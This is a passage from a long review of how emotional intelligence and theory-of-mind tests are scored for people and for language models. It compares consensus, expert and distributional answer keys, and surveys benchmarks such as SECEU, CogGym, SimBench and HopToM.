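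The correlation of 0.98 shows that the key is stable, but it is weak evidence that the key is right, because 21 people picked at random from the public would also produce a key close to the public's. On the 60/30/10 question, for example, "annoyed" would be their most common answer about nine times in ten, and their deviations on individual questions would partly cancel out over a long test.

If the experts agreed with one another more than ordinary people do, that would be better evidence of expertise, since a random sample of the public would have no such advantage. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0*, reported that they did, especially where research gives clearer answers, as with emotions in faces. But the experts agreed more on only three of the test's eight tasks, and the public agreed more on two others. Studying emotions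 also may not make someone good at reading them.

The critics' 2001 rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, accepted that the two keys now matched better but still considered the scoring a problem. The argument resumed in 2012, when Maul questioned the test's validity. *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012) reanalysed the sample of 5,000 and maintained that the scoring was sound. Two of the 2001 critics were milder this time, co-writing *Casting the First Stone of Validity Standards* (MacCann, Matthews and Roberts, 2012), subtitled "A Less Critical Perspective of the MSCEIT".

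### The test's authors change their minds

The 2025 revision, the MSCEIT 2, replaced consensus scoring with what its developers call veridical scoring, an idea they credit to Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews. Eight psychologists received a manual of 12 to 22 pages on the research in each of the test's four areas. They judged whether each option in 159 questions deserved full, partial or no credit, and then discussed their disagreements. The panel discarded six questions.

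Mayer and colleagues had considered other ways to decide the correct answers. They could have asked the person in a photograph what they felt, but this works for only some questions, and some people respond in unusual ways. They could also have derived every answer from one theory of emotion, but that would have tied the test to a theory that not all researchers accept.

The new method makes hard questions possible, since an answer can be correct even if few people choose it. The panel discarded only six questions, which suggests that informed people can agree on the answers to most questions of this kind, though, as with ToMBench, the panel members had discussed the answers first. The new key still left some arbitrary choices. When questions with videos of facial expressions turned out to be too easy, the researchers made them harder by no longer giving partial credit for answers that the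 panel had considered partly right.

### Reading minds from photographs of eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, developed by Simon Baron-Cohen and co-workers, uses consensus only to establish the answer key, then scores test-takers on ordinary accuracy. Each of its 36 photographs shows the area around a person's eyes, and the test-taker picks one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. According to *Attachment and Mentalizing Abilities in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, an independent panel of judges took the test and agreed on the correct answers. The pictures came from magazines, so the key reflects how the eyes look to other people, which may not match what the person pictured felt.

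The test became very popular, partly because it distinguishes autistic people from others and few adults get everything right. There is less evidence that it measures what it should. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, describe a review by Higgins's team of 1,461 articles, only 37% of which mentioned any evidence of validity beyond the test's appearing to cover the right material. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* gives the review's figures for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a test's questions correlate with one another (unlike Krippendorff's alpha). Across 132 studies it ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and 57.9% of the values were below 0.70, a common minimum.

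Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, examined nine existing datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. They tried two theories of which questions should go together, and neither fitted any of the datasets well. Murphy and Hall, who defend the test, reply that its agreement with other tests of emotion recognition matters most, and they calculate a correlation of about 0.4.

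Hendel and Brysbaert gave 227 adults four social tests, including a newer version of the Eyes test, to find out what such tests have in common. People who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. But their scores on the social tests were unrelated to how they rated their own social lives or their ability to recognise emotions. The self-ratings may be poor measures, so this doesn't prove that the tests miss social skill. However, one of the four tests takes its answers from a theory of emotion and had the same problem, which suggests that a better answer key wouldn't solve everything.

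### Emotional intelligence tests for language models

Consensus scoring reached language models in 2023, when Wang, Li and colleagues published SECEU, a test with 40 short stories, in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*. For each story, the test-taker divides ten points among four emotions according to how strongly a character would feel each. They gave the test to 541 students and used the students' average points for each emotion as the answer key. A person's score on a story is the Euclidean distance between their points and those averages, so lower is better.

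In one story, a girl's model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off. She inspects it and finds a part she could improve. The first row below shows the published averages, and the other rows are invented answers.

| | Expectant | Excited | Joyful | Frustrated | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 541 students | 3.56 | 3.09 | 1.78 | 1.57 | |
| Sees mainly expectation | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.01 |
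| Sees mainly frustration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6.40 |
| Gives every emotion the same | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.69 |

The first invented test-taker ranks the emotions in the same order as the students' averages, but scores worse than someone who expresses no opinion. This happens because averaging many people's answers cancels out the high and low ones, so the answer key is less extreme than most of the individual answers.

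The students' average distance across the whole test was 2.79. Giving every emotion 2.5 points produces a distance of 1.69 on this story and 1.12 on another published one, about a woman with incurable cancer. The mean of the two, 1.40, equals the best overall score among the 541 students. Other stories may have more lopsided averages, so two examples can't show how the strategy would do on all 40, but they do show that a moderate answer can score as well as a perceptive one.

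GPT-4 had an average distance of 1.89, which Wang and colleagues converted to an "emotional quotient" of 117 on a scale where the human average is 100. This ranked it above 89% of the students. The result is now dated, and the quotient measures closeness to the average student. They also checked whether models and people did well on the same stories. Vicuna, a small open model, had an above-average quotient of 105, but its pattern of strengths and weaknesses was unrelated to the human one. Koala, another small model, scored only 83, but its pattern was much closer to people's.

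Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 the verbal parts of the Russian MSCEIT three times. It scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing them, and 85 to 88 for using them to help thinking. It did worst, at 73 to 81, when choosing which feelings would help someone with a particular activity. It is unclear whether these low scores show a weakness, because most analyses of people's scores haven't found a separate ability to use emotions.

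Later tests for models moved away from consensus, as the MSCEIT did. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes EQ-Bench, which keeps SECEU's idea of rating several emotions but replaces the crowd's averages with answers chosen by experts. EQ-Bench also drops the rule that the points must add up to a fixed total.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used five tests whose answer keys came from theories, research or experts. Six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times around the start of 2025. The human scores come from the studies that introduced the tests.

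| What the test covers | Source of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone with a negative emotion | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| Working out what someone feels | A theory of what causes each emotion | 60% | 78% |
| Recognising two emotions in one episode | Theory and research on emotional cues | 67% | 85% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | Strategies classed as helpful or harmful | 56% | 86% |
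| Handling other people's emotions at work | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

In one question from the last test, a colleague in tears says he is being dismissed, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening to him at the risk of being late, and cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him. A sensible person could do either, but only one is correct under the theory. The models may have done better partly because they were trained on more psychology. Their training data may also have included some of the questions, since the full question lists of three of the tests are available online. That can't easily explain their 86% score on questions about regulating one's own emotions, because those questions are under copyright and not freely published.

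Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, with its own key, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. On average, people agreed with the original keys 62% of the time and with ChatGPT's 63%, but individual tests differed much more. Agreement rose from 69% to 93% on the test about helping someone with a negative emotion, and fell from 68% to 47% on the test about recognising two emotions. A similar average can come from a mix of questions that are too easy and questions whose keys many people reject.

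The newest test follows the MSCEIT's division of emotional intelligence but adds conversation. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models from 2025 480 expert-written items in Chinese and English. Some items had a correct answer. In others, the model replied to a person in distress, and judges compared its replies with those of other models. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, at 63% in Chinese and 54% in English, but came last for conversation in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi-k2 was among the top two for conversation in both languages, though its accuracy was only 52% in Chinese and 47% in English. GPT-5 tended to list solutions where the judges preferred sympathy. Knowing the expected label for a feeling and responding in a way people like therefore appear to be different skills.

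All nine models found hidden emotions harder to recognise than obvious ones, and all did worse on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. GPT-5 scored 58% on them in Chinese and 32% in English, although its developers work mainly in English, so the translation or the answer key may be partly responsible. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining what is wrong with it, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer in the key is "aversion/dissatisfaction". Both seem reasonable, but Lv and colleagues' accuracy score counts "grievance" as a failure to recognise the emotion, no matter how many human readers would have chosen it.

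## How well do language models reproduce the spread of human answers?

A model that answers "grievance" may have misread the junior employee, or it may have picked an answer that a third of readers would also pick. To find out whether a model predicts this disagreement, a researcher needs the probability it assigns to each option. The three ways to get these probabilities can give very different results for the same model.

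### Three ways to obtain a distribution

Suppose a researcher asks a model how someone who says "Fine, do what you want" feels, with the options A (annoyed), B (hurt) and C (indifferent). Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each one they calculate a probability for every possible next token. If the developer makes these probabilities available, the researcher can read off the ones for "A", "B" and "C".

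Another method, repeated sampling, is to ask the question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how random each reply is. At 0, the model always writes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the model replies with only a letter, sampling at temperature 1 is just a slower and noisier way to measure the token probabilities. If it reasons in writing first, the results can differ from those probabilities because the reasoning may vary each time.

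The researcher can also ask the model for percentages, such as how many readers out of 100 would choose each option. The reply is then a forecast of other people's answers, and may be only weakly related to the answer the model itself would choose.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to compare the methods. They told models the coin's probability of landing heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from those given in the prompt. The models did much better when they wrote out a series of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

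The same thing happened when they asked five models of the time how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from each group's real answers. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363.

| Method | GPT-4 | Anthropic's Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| A series of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
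| Token probabilities | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |

GPT-4's token probabilities matched these groups' answers less well than a guess made with no knowledge of the groups would, but the percentages it stated were fairly accurate. Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Opus had an error of 0.226 when describing the distribution and 0.325 when producing answers, a gap of 44%. Part of the gap is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

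The best method depends on what the model is for. A developer who wants to know which messages will divide readers can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, but simulating 100 readers, each with an answer, requires sampled answers that reproduce the spread of human answers.

### CogGym: 258 experiments and 50 models

The most recent broad comparison is CogGym, which Wu and colleagues released in September 2026. It contains 258 experiments from 100 published papers, on subjects that include theory of mind, moral judgment, language and physical reasoning. They gave these to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with instructions and answer scales that closely matched what the human participants had seen. (Many of the models could only take the text experiments.)

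R² is the squared correlation between a model's average answers, over ten runs, and people's average answers. It shows whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's from one question to the next. Divergence is the distance between the model's and people's full distributions of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this measure, the models stated percentages. The human figures come from comparing random halves of the participants with each other.

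| Experiments | Best model's R² | Human R² | Best model's divergence | Human divergence | Divergence of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The best percentages stated by models cover almost four fifths of the distance from a uniform guess to the human figure on text, but less than a fifth on video.

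The human R² may be a demanding standard, since both halves come from the same study. Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the best R² overall. On three of the 15, Gemini was closer to the original participants than the new participants were. Gemini's R² varied widely, from near-perfect on some experiments to about 0.2 or lower on two of the video experiments.

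Progress has been slower than on mathematics or coding. On text, GPT-4o, from 2024, has an R² of 0.52, and the much newer GPT-5.2 has 0.51. Among models whose size is public, larger ones fit human judgments better, but Wu and colleagues found no detectable improvement in newer models on text after controlling for size. They suggest that developers can train models on mathematics and code with automatically checked answers but have nothing similar for graded human judgments. The newest models in the comparison date from April 2026, so it doesn't show whether later ones have closed the gap.

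### How much of the spread does sampling recover?

Wu and colleagues asked the models to state percentages because repeated sampling produced far too little variety. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%.

Gemini's median divergence on text experiments was 0.11 with stated percentages. With ten sampled answers it was 0.29, no better than a uniform guess. Sampling gave the worse result in 91% of the text experiments.

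However, a model can vary its answers in ways that people don't, so more variety doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5.2 varied the most of these four models, but Claude Opus 4.7 tracked people's average answers slightly better (0.55 against 0.51) and also stated slightly better percentages.

Running a model more times doesn't help reproduce the spread of human answers either. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", found that a model gave nearly identical ratings each time, even at a temperature of 1. Temperature can only use the uncertainty already in the model's probabilities. If a model gives "annoyed" a probability of 0.99, then 100 runs at temperature 1 will produce about 99 votes for "annoyed". This variation resembles one reader's occasional slips and doesn't show how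 many readers would answer "hurt".

### Where models misjudge other minds

In CogGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, not theory of mind. But results varied so much within each subject that it is hard to predict how well a model will do on a task just from knowing that the task tests theory of mind. In one experiment on judging how much someone else knows, Gemini's R² was 0.84, close to the 0.89 that new human participants achieved.

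One of the clearest failures involved a picture from the same paper. Pirates land on an island and walk straight to where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated this 82 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. Gemini answered 80 to 85 on some runs, explaining that the pirates had ignored a nearby map, and 20 to 30 on others. Averaging those runs would give a moderate rating that Gemini never gave.

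In another example, participants had to infer what a speaker meant. Fred has bought a new laptop, and when a friend asks whether it was expensive, he says, "It cost $51." Participants judged how likely various prices were. They gave the literal $51 only about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000, presumably because few new laptops cost $51. Gemini put 100% on $51 every time, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it on average. Claude Opus put at least 90% on $51 in five runs and rated every price the same in the other five. Its answers varied widely between runs, but there may be no human reader who held either view. Wu and colleagues chose both examples from the cases where models and people disagreed most, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

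### Do models differ because they are better than people?

A model's answers might differ from people's because it reasons better than most of them, in which case a low resemblance score would be a poor reason to criticise it. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on the 11 experiments whose original papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini also matched people's answers better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (a correlation of 0.72). If better reasoning caused the divergence, that correlation should have been negative.

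This is reasonable evidence about CogGym, but it isn't conclusive for social reasoning in general. With 11 experiments, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.19 and 0.93. Wu and colleagues also deliberately chose experiments in which people perform close to the best possible level, so models could do only slightly better than people. Most of the other experiments, such as those about blame, have no answer key by which a model could outperform people.

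On tasks with a clear measure of success, language models can match or outperform the average person without reproducing the variation among people. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play repeated games against computer opponents that tried to anticipate their moves. In rock-paper-scissors, where opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned, GPT-5 adapted better than people did. In a second game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 and people earned about the same. People varied more in how often they changed their choice than copies of any one model did.

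### False beliefs: do the same cues matter?

Two studies used false-belief stories to test whether a model learns from text alone to respond to the cues that people use. The earlier one is now mainly of historical interest. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave a version of GPT-3 and human participants six theory-of-mind tasks, together called EPITOME. On the false-belief task, GPT-3 scored 74% and people scored 83%. In another task, a speaker in a room with a broken heater says that it's cold. People were less likely to interpret this as a request if the speaker knew the heater was broken, but GPT-3 favoured "yes, it's a request" in every story.

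EPITOME's most useful test went beyond accuracy to check whether a model's probabilities fully account for people's answers. Jones and colleagues first predicted people's answers from the model's probabilities, then added one more fact to the prediction, such as whether the character had seen the object move. If the added fact improves the prediction, people are responding to something that the model's probabilities don't capture. The added fact improved the prediction on all four tasks where the researchers had varied what a character knew.

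In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the false-belief part with 41 open models. Each of the 192 short passages ends with a line such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the score depends on whether the model gives "box" or "basket" the higher probability. In 14 models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether John had seen the book move, always in the right direction. The best models scored 74.5% and the average model scored 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of John's knowledge on human readers.

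The best model explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage, but even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%. Each of the 613 participants completed only one passage, so there were only about three human answers per passage.

Trott and colleagues also found a cue that affects models and people about equally. Both were more likely to name the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" may suggest that John is wrong, and a model could learn that from the way people use the word. Tracking who saw what probably requires more than learning how a word is used. The study left out the leading commercial models, and its largest models were of modest size, so it is evidence about what fairly small models learn from text, not about what current models can do.

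### Why further training can narrow the spread

After a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, examined what this instruction tuning does to forecasts of human answers. SimBench combines 20 datasets, most of them about people's own opinions, choices and knowledge, so it bears on social reasoning only indirectly. Its score compares a model's distance from people with that of a uniform guess:

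score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ uniform guess's distance)

Suppose 70% of readers say Omar doesn't want more stew. A uniform guess has a total variation distance of 0.2. A model that states 60% has a distance of 0.1 and scores 50, while a model that is certain he doesn't want more has a distance of 0.3 and scores −50. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models did worse than a uniform guess.

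They then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and tuning made forecasts worse on the most contested questions, those above about 80% of the maximum possible entropy. For a yes-or-no question, that threshold is a split of roughly 76 to 24, so Omar's question would fall just inside the range where tuning hurts.

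Hu and colleagues attribute this to the asymmetry of KL divergence. Pre-training minimises KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of text that people wrote and q is the model's distribution. This severely penalises the model for giving a very low probability to something people write, so it learns to cover every common answer. Training on human ratings in effect minimises KL(q‖σ), where σ favours answers that earn high ratings. This penalises the model for writing badly rated answers but very little for omitting well-rated ones, so it can do well by settling on a single good answer.

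A statistical breakdown supports this account. Tuning had a direct benefit of 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, which outweighed the 1.74 points they lost from narrower distributions. Hu and colleagues used the method that suited each kind of model, token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the tuned ones, so some of the difference may come from the method and not from the training.

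### Reasoning and contested labels

Many recent models have also been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A program checks the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Ni and colleagues tested whether these models are better at predicting annotators' disagreements. Three of their five datasets consist of labels for positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts, and the other two cover hate speech and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

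The 60 setups combined three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes, two ways of obtaining a distribution, and prompts with or without examples. The table shows how often the first option in each row came closer to the annotators' answers with everything else the same. On the contested items, at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority.

| Comparison | Random items | Contested items |
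|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages against repeated sampling | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reinforcement on checkable answers against other models | 62% | 18% |
| Other models with step-by-step reasoning against without | 72% | 70% |

Sampling's one advantage was in identifying the majority label, where stated percentages won only 28% of the comparisons. A developer who picks a method because it matches gold labels well could therefore end up with the one that is worse at predicting disagreement.

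Reinforcement learning on checkable answers harmed predictions most where annotators disagreed most, and making those models reason for longer rarely helped. Step-by-step reasoning did help the other models, so reasoning itself is unlikely to be the cause. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one right answer everywhere. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, and the related model V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's discussed how people of different backgrounds might react.

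There is little evidence for that explanation, though it is plausible. The forty cases were chosen because the models disagreed, so they can't show how either model usually reasons, and what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Four of the five "reinforcement" models were also smaller models trained to imitate R1's output, and had not had reinforcement training themselves. On SimBench, however, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and barely changed DeepSeek-V3's, so its benefit may depend on the task.

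The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators on contested emotion labels, for prompts without examples. ModernBERT is a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of annotators' shares.

| Model | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
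| Reinforcement on checkable answers | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

On every item in this set, between a third and a half of the annotators gave the minority answer, so a program that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.17. The language models' average error was larger than that, and ModernBERT's lead may reflect little more than a tendency to give moderate answers.

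### Training on people's answers

The random items are better evidence that training on human disagreement works, because they also test whether a model can predict when people agree. DeBERTa, another small model trained on annotators' shares, had a variance correlation of 0.53 for negative emotions, compared with 0.44 for the best language model. It also did better on positive and ambiguous emotions. The method doesn't always work, though. On the helpfulness of chatbot replies, DeBERTa's correlation was close to 0 and the language models did better.

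The idea comes partly from research on images. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues trained image classifiers on the spread of people's labels for each picture, known as soft labels. These classifiers performed better on unfamiliar images than classifiers trained on single labels. Soft labels also helped a language model in Kohli's entailment experiment, described earlier.

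Training on a wide range of human behaviour has had mixed results. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. In SimBench, it improved on the base model by preserving the spread of answers on contested questions, but it scored 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. In CogGym, its R² on text was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the instruction-tuned version. Training on human choices seems to preserve the variety in a model's answers, but not to provide all the benefits of instruction tuning.

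### Sarcasm, irony and individual annotators

In 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in which teams could train on human disagreement for two tasks that involve a speaker's intentions. The sarcasm task used the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. The irony task used 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with each reply judged for irony by about five people.

| System | Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | Irony (Manhattan) |
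|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 |
| PromotionGo | – | 0.428 |
| Most common distribution every time | 1.170 | 0.518 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 |

Opt-ICL's lead over DeMeVa on sarcasm and over PromotionGo on irony could be due to chance. The improvement over the simple baseline was much larger for sarcasm than for irony. On irony, Opt-ICL's estimates of the share of people who said yes were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because each reply had only about five annotators.

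Opt-ICL, the overall winner, is a 12-billion-parameter model that predicts one annotator's answers at a time. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, first trained it on more than 40 datasets with varied human answers, and then on the competition's data. Its prompt contains the annotator's demographic details and as many of that person's earlier answers as will fit, about 29 for sarcasm and 16 for irony. Sorensen and Choi removed each component in turn to measure how much it helped predict individuals' answers.

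| Version | Sarcasm (average error ÷ range) | Irony (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 |
| Only one earlier answer | 0.185 | 0.305 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 |
| No training on the competition's data | 0.191 | 0.316 |
| Most common label every time | 0.239 | 0.316 |

An annotator's earlier answers helped considerably more than demographics, which made no difference on sarcasm and a small difference on irony. Training on the competition's data mattered most, and without it the system did no better than the baseline on irony. A larger model only partly made up for the lack of extra training. With 27 billion parameters and neither kind of extra training, a model had an error of 0.176 on sarcasm, which was lower than that of the 12-billion-parameter version without extra training but higher than that of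 the full system.

The sarcasm data was a weak test of demographics because it recorded only age and gender and had gaps. McMaster's team built demographic information into a smaller model and found that nationality and ethnicity gave the largest gains. Demographics may be more useful to a system that can't see how a person has answered before. For example, a reader's nationality gives some hint about whether they grew up with the custom of refusing food once, but a few of their earlier judgments about polite refusals would be much more informative.

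## When is a single correct answer the better standard?

The question about Noor's oat milk has one correct answer. Noor didn't see her coworker swap the milk, so a reader who says she believes the pitcher contains almond milk has made a mistake. A forecast of how each reader will answer is useful for questions on which people can reasonably differ.

Distributional scoring would make that mistake part of the target. The students who took ToMBench got about 13% of its false-belief questions wrong. If 13 readers in 100 answer Noor's question wrong, a model that gives "oat milk" a probability of 1 has a total variation distance of 0.13 from the readers' answers. A model that gives it 0.87 has a distance of 0, so it scores better for being less sure of an answer that is clear from the story.

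The effect is much larger on questions that most people get wrong. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HopToM, a test with questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" The researchers planned who would see or hear about each event before they wrote the stories, so the correct answer follows from the plan. Four models answered 1,000 questions, and 20 people answered a small selection of them.

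| Accuracy (%) | First-order | Fourth-order | Fifth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four models | 73.5 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average with extended reasoning | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The participants couldn't reread the stories, which probably explains why they did badly even on first-order questions. The models had the text in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show that models reason better than a careful reader would. But only scoring against an answer key could show that a model did better than these participants. A model that matched the participants' answers would get fourth-order questions wrong more than nine times in ten.

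### Human-level and human-like

Ying and colleagues argue for scoring models against distributions of human answers, but only when testing whether a model is human-like. A human-like model has patterns of answers similar to people's, including their doubts, disagreements and mistakes, while a human-level model is at least as accurate as people. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than human-level at arithmetic but is not human-like.

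They accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive for tasks with an independent standard of correctness, such as proving theorems. They also leave open which applications need human-like models. But for subjective matters such as humour or social appropriateness, they call a fixed answer key "fundamentally misguided". Tests of theory of mind contain both kinds of question. A tutor working out what a pupil misunderstood should be accurate, while a program that simulates an audience should reproduce the audience's misunderstandings.

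Prejudice is another reason for caution, and Ying and colleagues agree that models shouldn't learn people's racial or gender prejudices. Suppose two versions of a story differ only in whether Emma or Tom leaves a message unanswered, and suppose 60% of annotators say that Emma is upset, while 70% say that Tom is busy. A model must treat Emma and Tom differently to match both soft labels. A builder who wants equal treatment can write a key that requires the same answer for both. But a key based on the majority vote would make the unequal treatment worse, because it would accept only "upset" for Emma and only "busy" for Tom. The raw votes would at least let a researcher discover the problem.

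### Cost and decisions

Keyed tests are cheap to run. Chung and colleagues tested Jev, a model that chooses from listed options and gives a probability for each, for about three cents per 1,000 questions. At that rate, all 11,117 questions in their collection would cost about 33 cents. Collecting 25 human answers to each question would take roughly 278,000 answers, which would cost about 23,000 dollars at 20 seconds per answer and the 15 dollars an hour that Ying and colleagues paid. A benchmark's builders would pay this only once, and writing and checking answer keys also costs money, but few research groups could afford that much for every new benchmark.

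Accuracy is also easier to compare across models than a distributional score, which can change greatly with the method of obtaining probabilities. But accuracy still depends on the question format. On HopToM's stories, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it wrote its own answers and 92.4% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, from 55.4% to 58.3%.

Many uses of social reasoning end in a single decision. Chung and colleagues describe a dialogue program that keeps several guesses about what its partner believes or wants, and bases its reply on the one with the highest confidence. For such a program, the accuracy of the top guess matters most.

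The top guess isn't always the best basis for a decision, though. Suppose an assistant can suggest phoning the friend who wrote "Fine, do what you want", and gives "hurt" a probability of 0.3. If a needless call costs 1 and ignoring a hurt friend costs 5, the average costs are

calling: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

not calling: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

The assistant should suggest the call even though the friend is more likely to be annoyed. A test could mark that decision right or wrong, but only after someone had decided how bad each outcome would be.

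### Matching answers or matching the computation

Both kinds of score compare a model's answers with some standard. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that this leaves out the more important question of how the model reached its answers. They describe social reasoning as a function:

f(A) = M

An observer sees what someone does (A) and infers their state of mind (M) through a computation (f). A researcher can ask whether a model infers the same M as people, or whether it uses the same f. A lookup table of multiplication answers matches people's answers without multiplying anything. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, a standard check of whether animals recognise their own reflection, without recognising itself.

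Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the dispute about whether language models have theory of mind. Both sides can be right about their evidence. Researchers who think models have it mostly cite correct answers, while those who disagree mostly cite failures on slightly altered stories, which suggest that the models use a different computation.

Soft labels are open to the same objection, because a table that stored the human vote shares for every question would match people's answers exactly without reasoning. Questions with definite answers may be more useful here because a researcher can change one fact in a story and know in advance how the answer should change. Hu and colleagues recommend BigToM partly because it allows such controlled changes.

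Altered stories can also mislead. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Several models correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. People also do worse on altered stories like this, and a model may fail because it lacks knowledge about materials and doesn't connect transparency with seeing. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to measure people's performance instead of assuming that it is perfect. Researchers can then use human answers to check whether a question is fair, while still scoring models against the correct answer.

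Researchers can also examine a model's computation directly. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They gave it pairs of prompts, copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) from one run into the other, and measured how far this shifted the model from the correct answer towards the alternative.

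One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a group in later layers retrieved the answer. The first group also responded to photographs that had gone out of date, and to Python variables that kept an old value after the original changed. The heads' effects on belief questions correlated at 0.90 with their effects on code. Adding a signal taken from the photograph prompts changed answers about beliefs slightly more than adding one taken from belief prompts.

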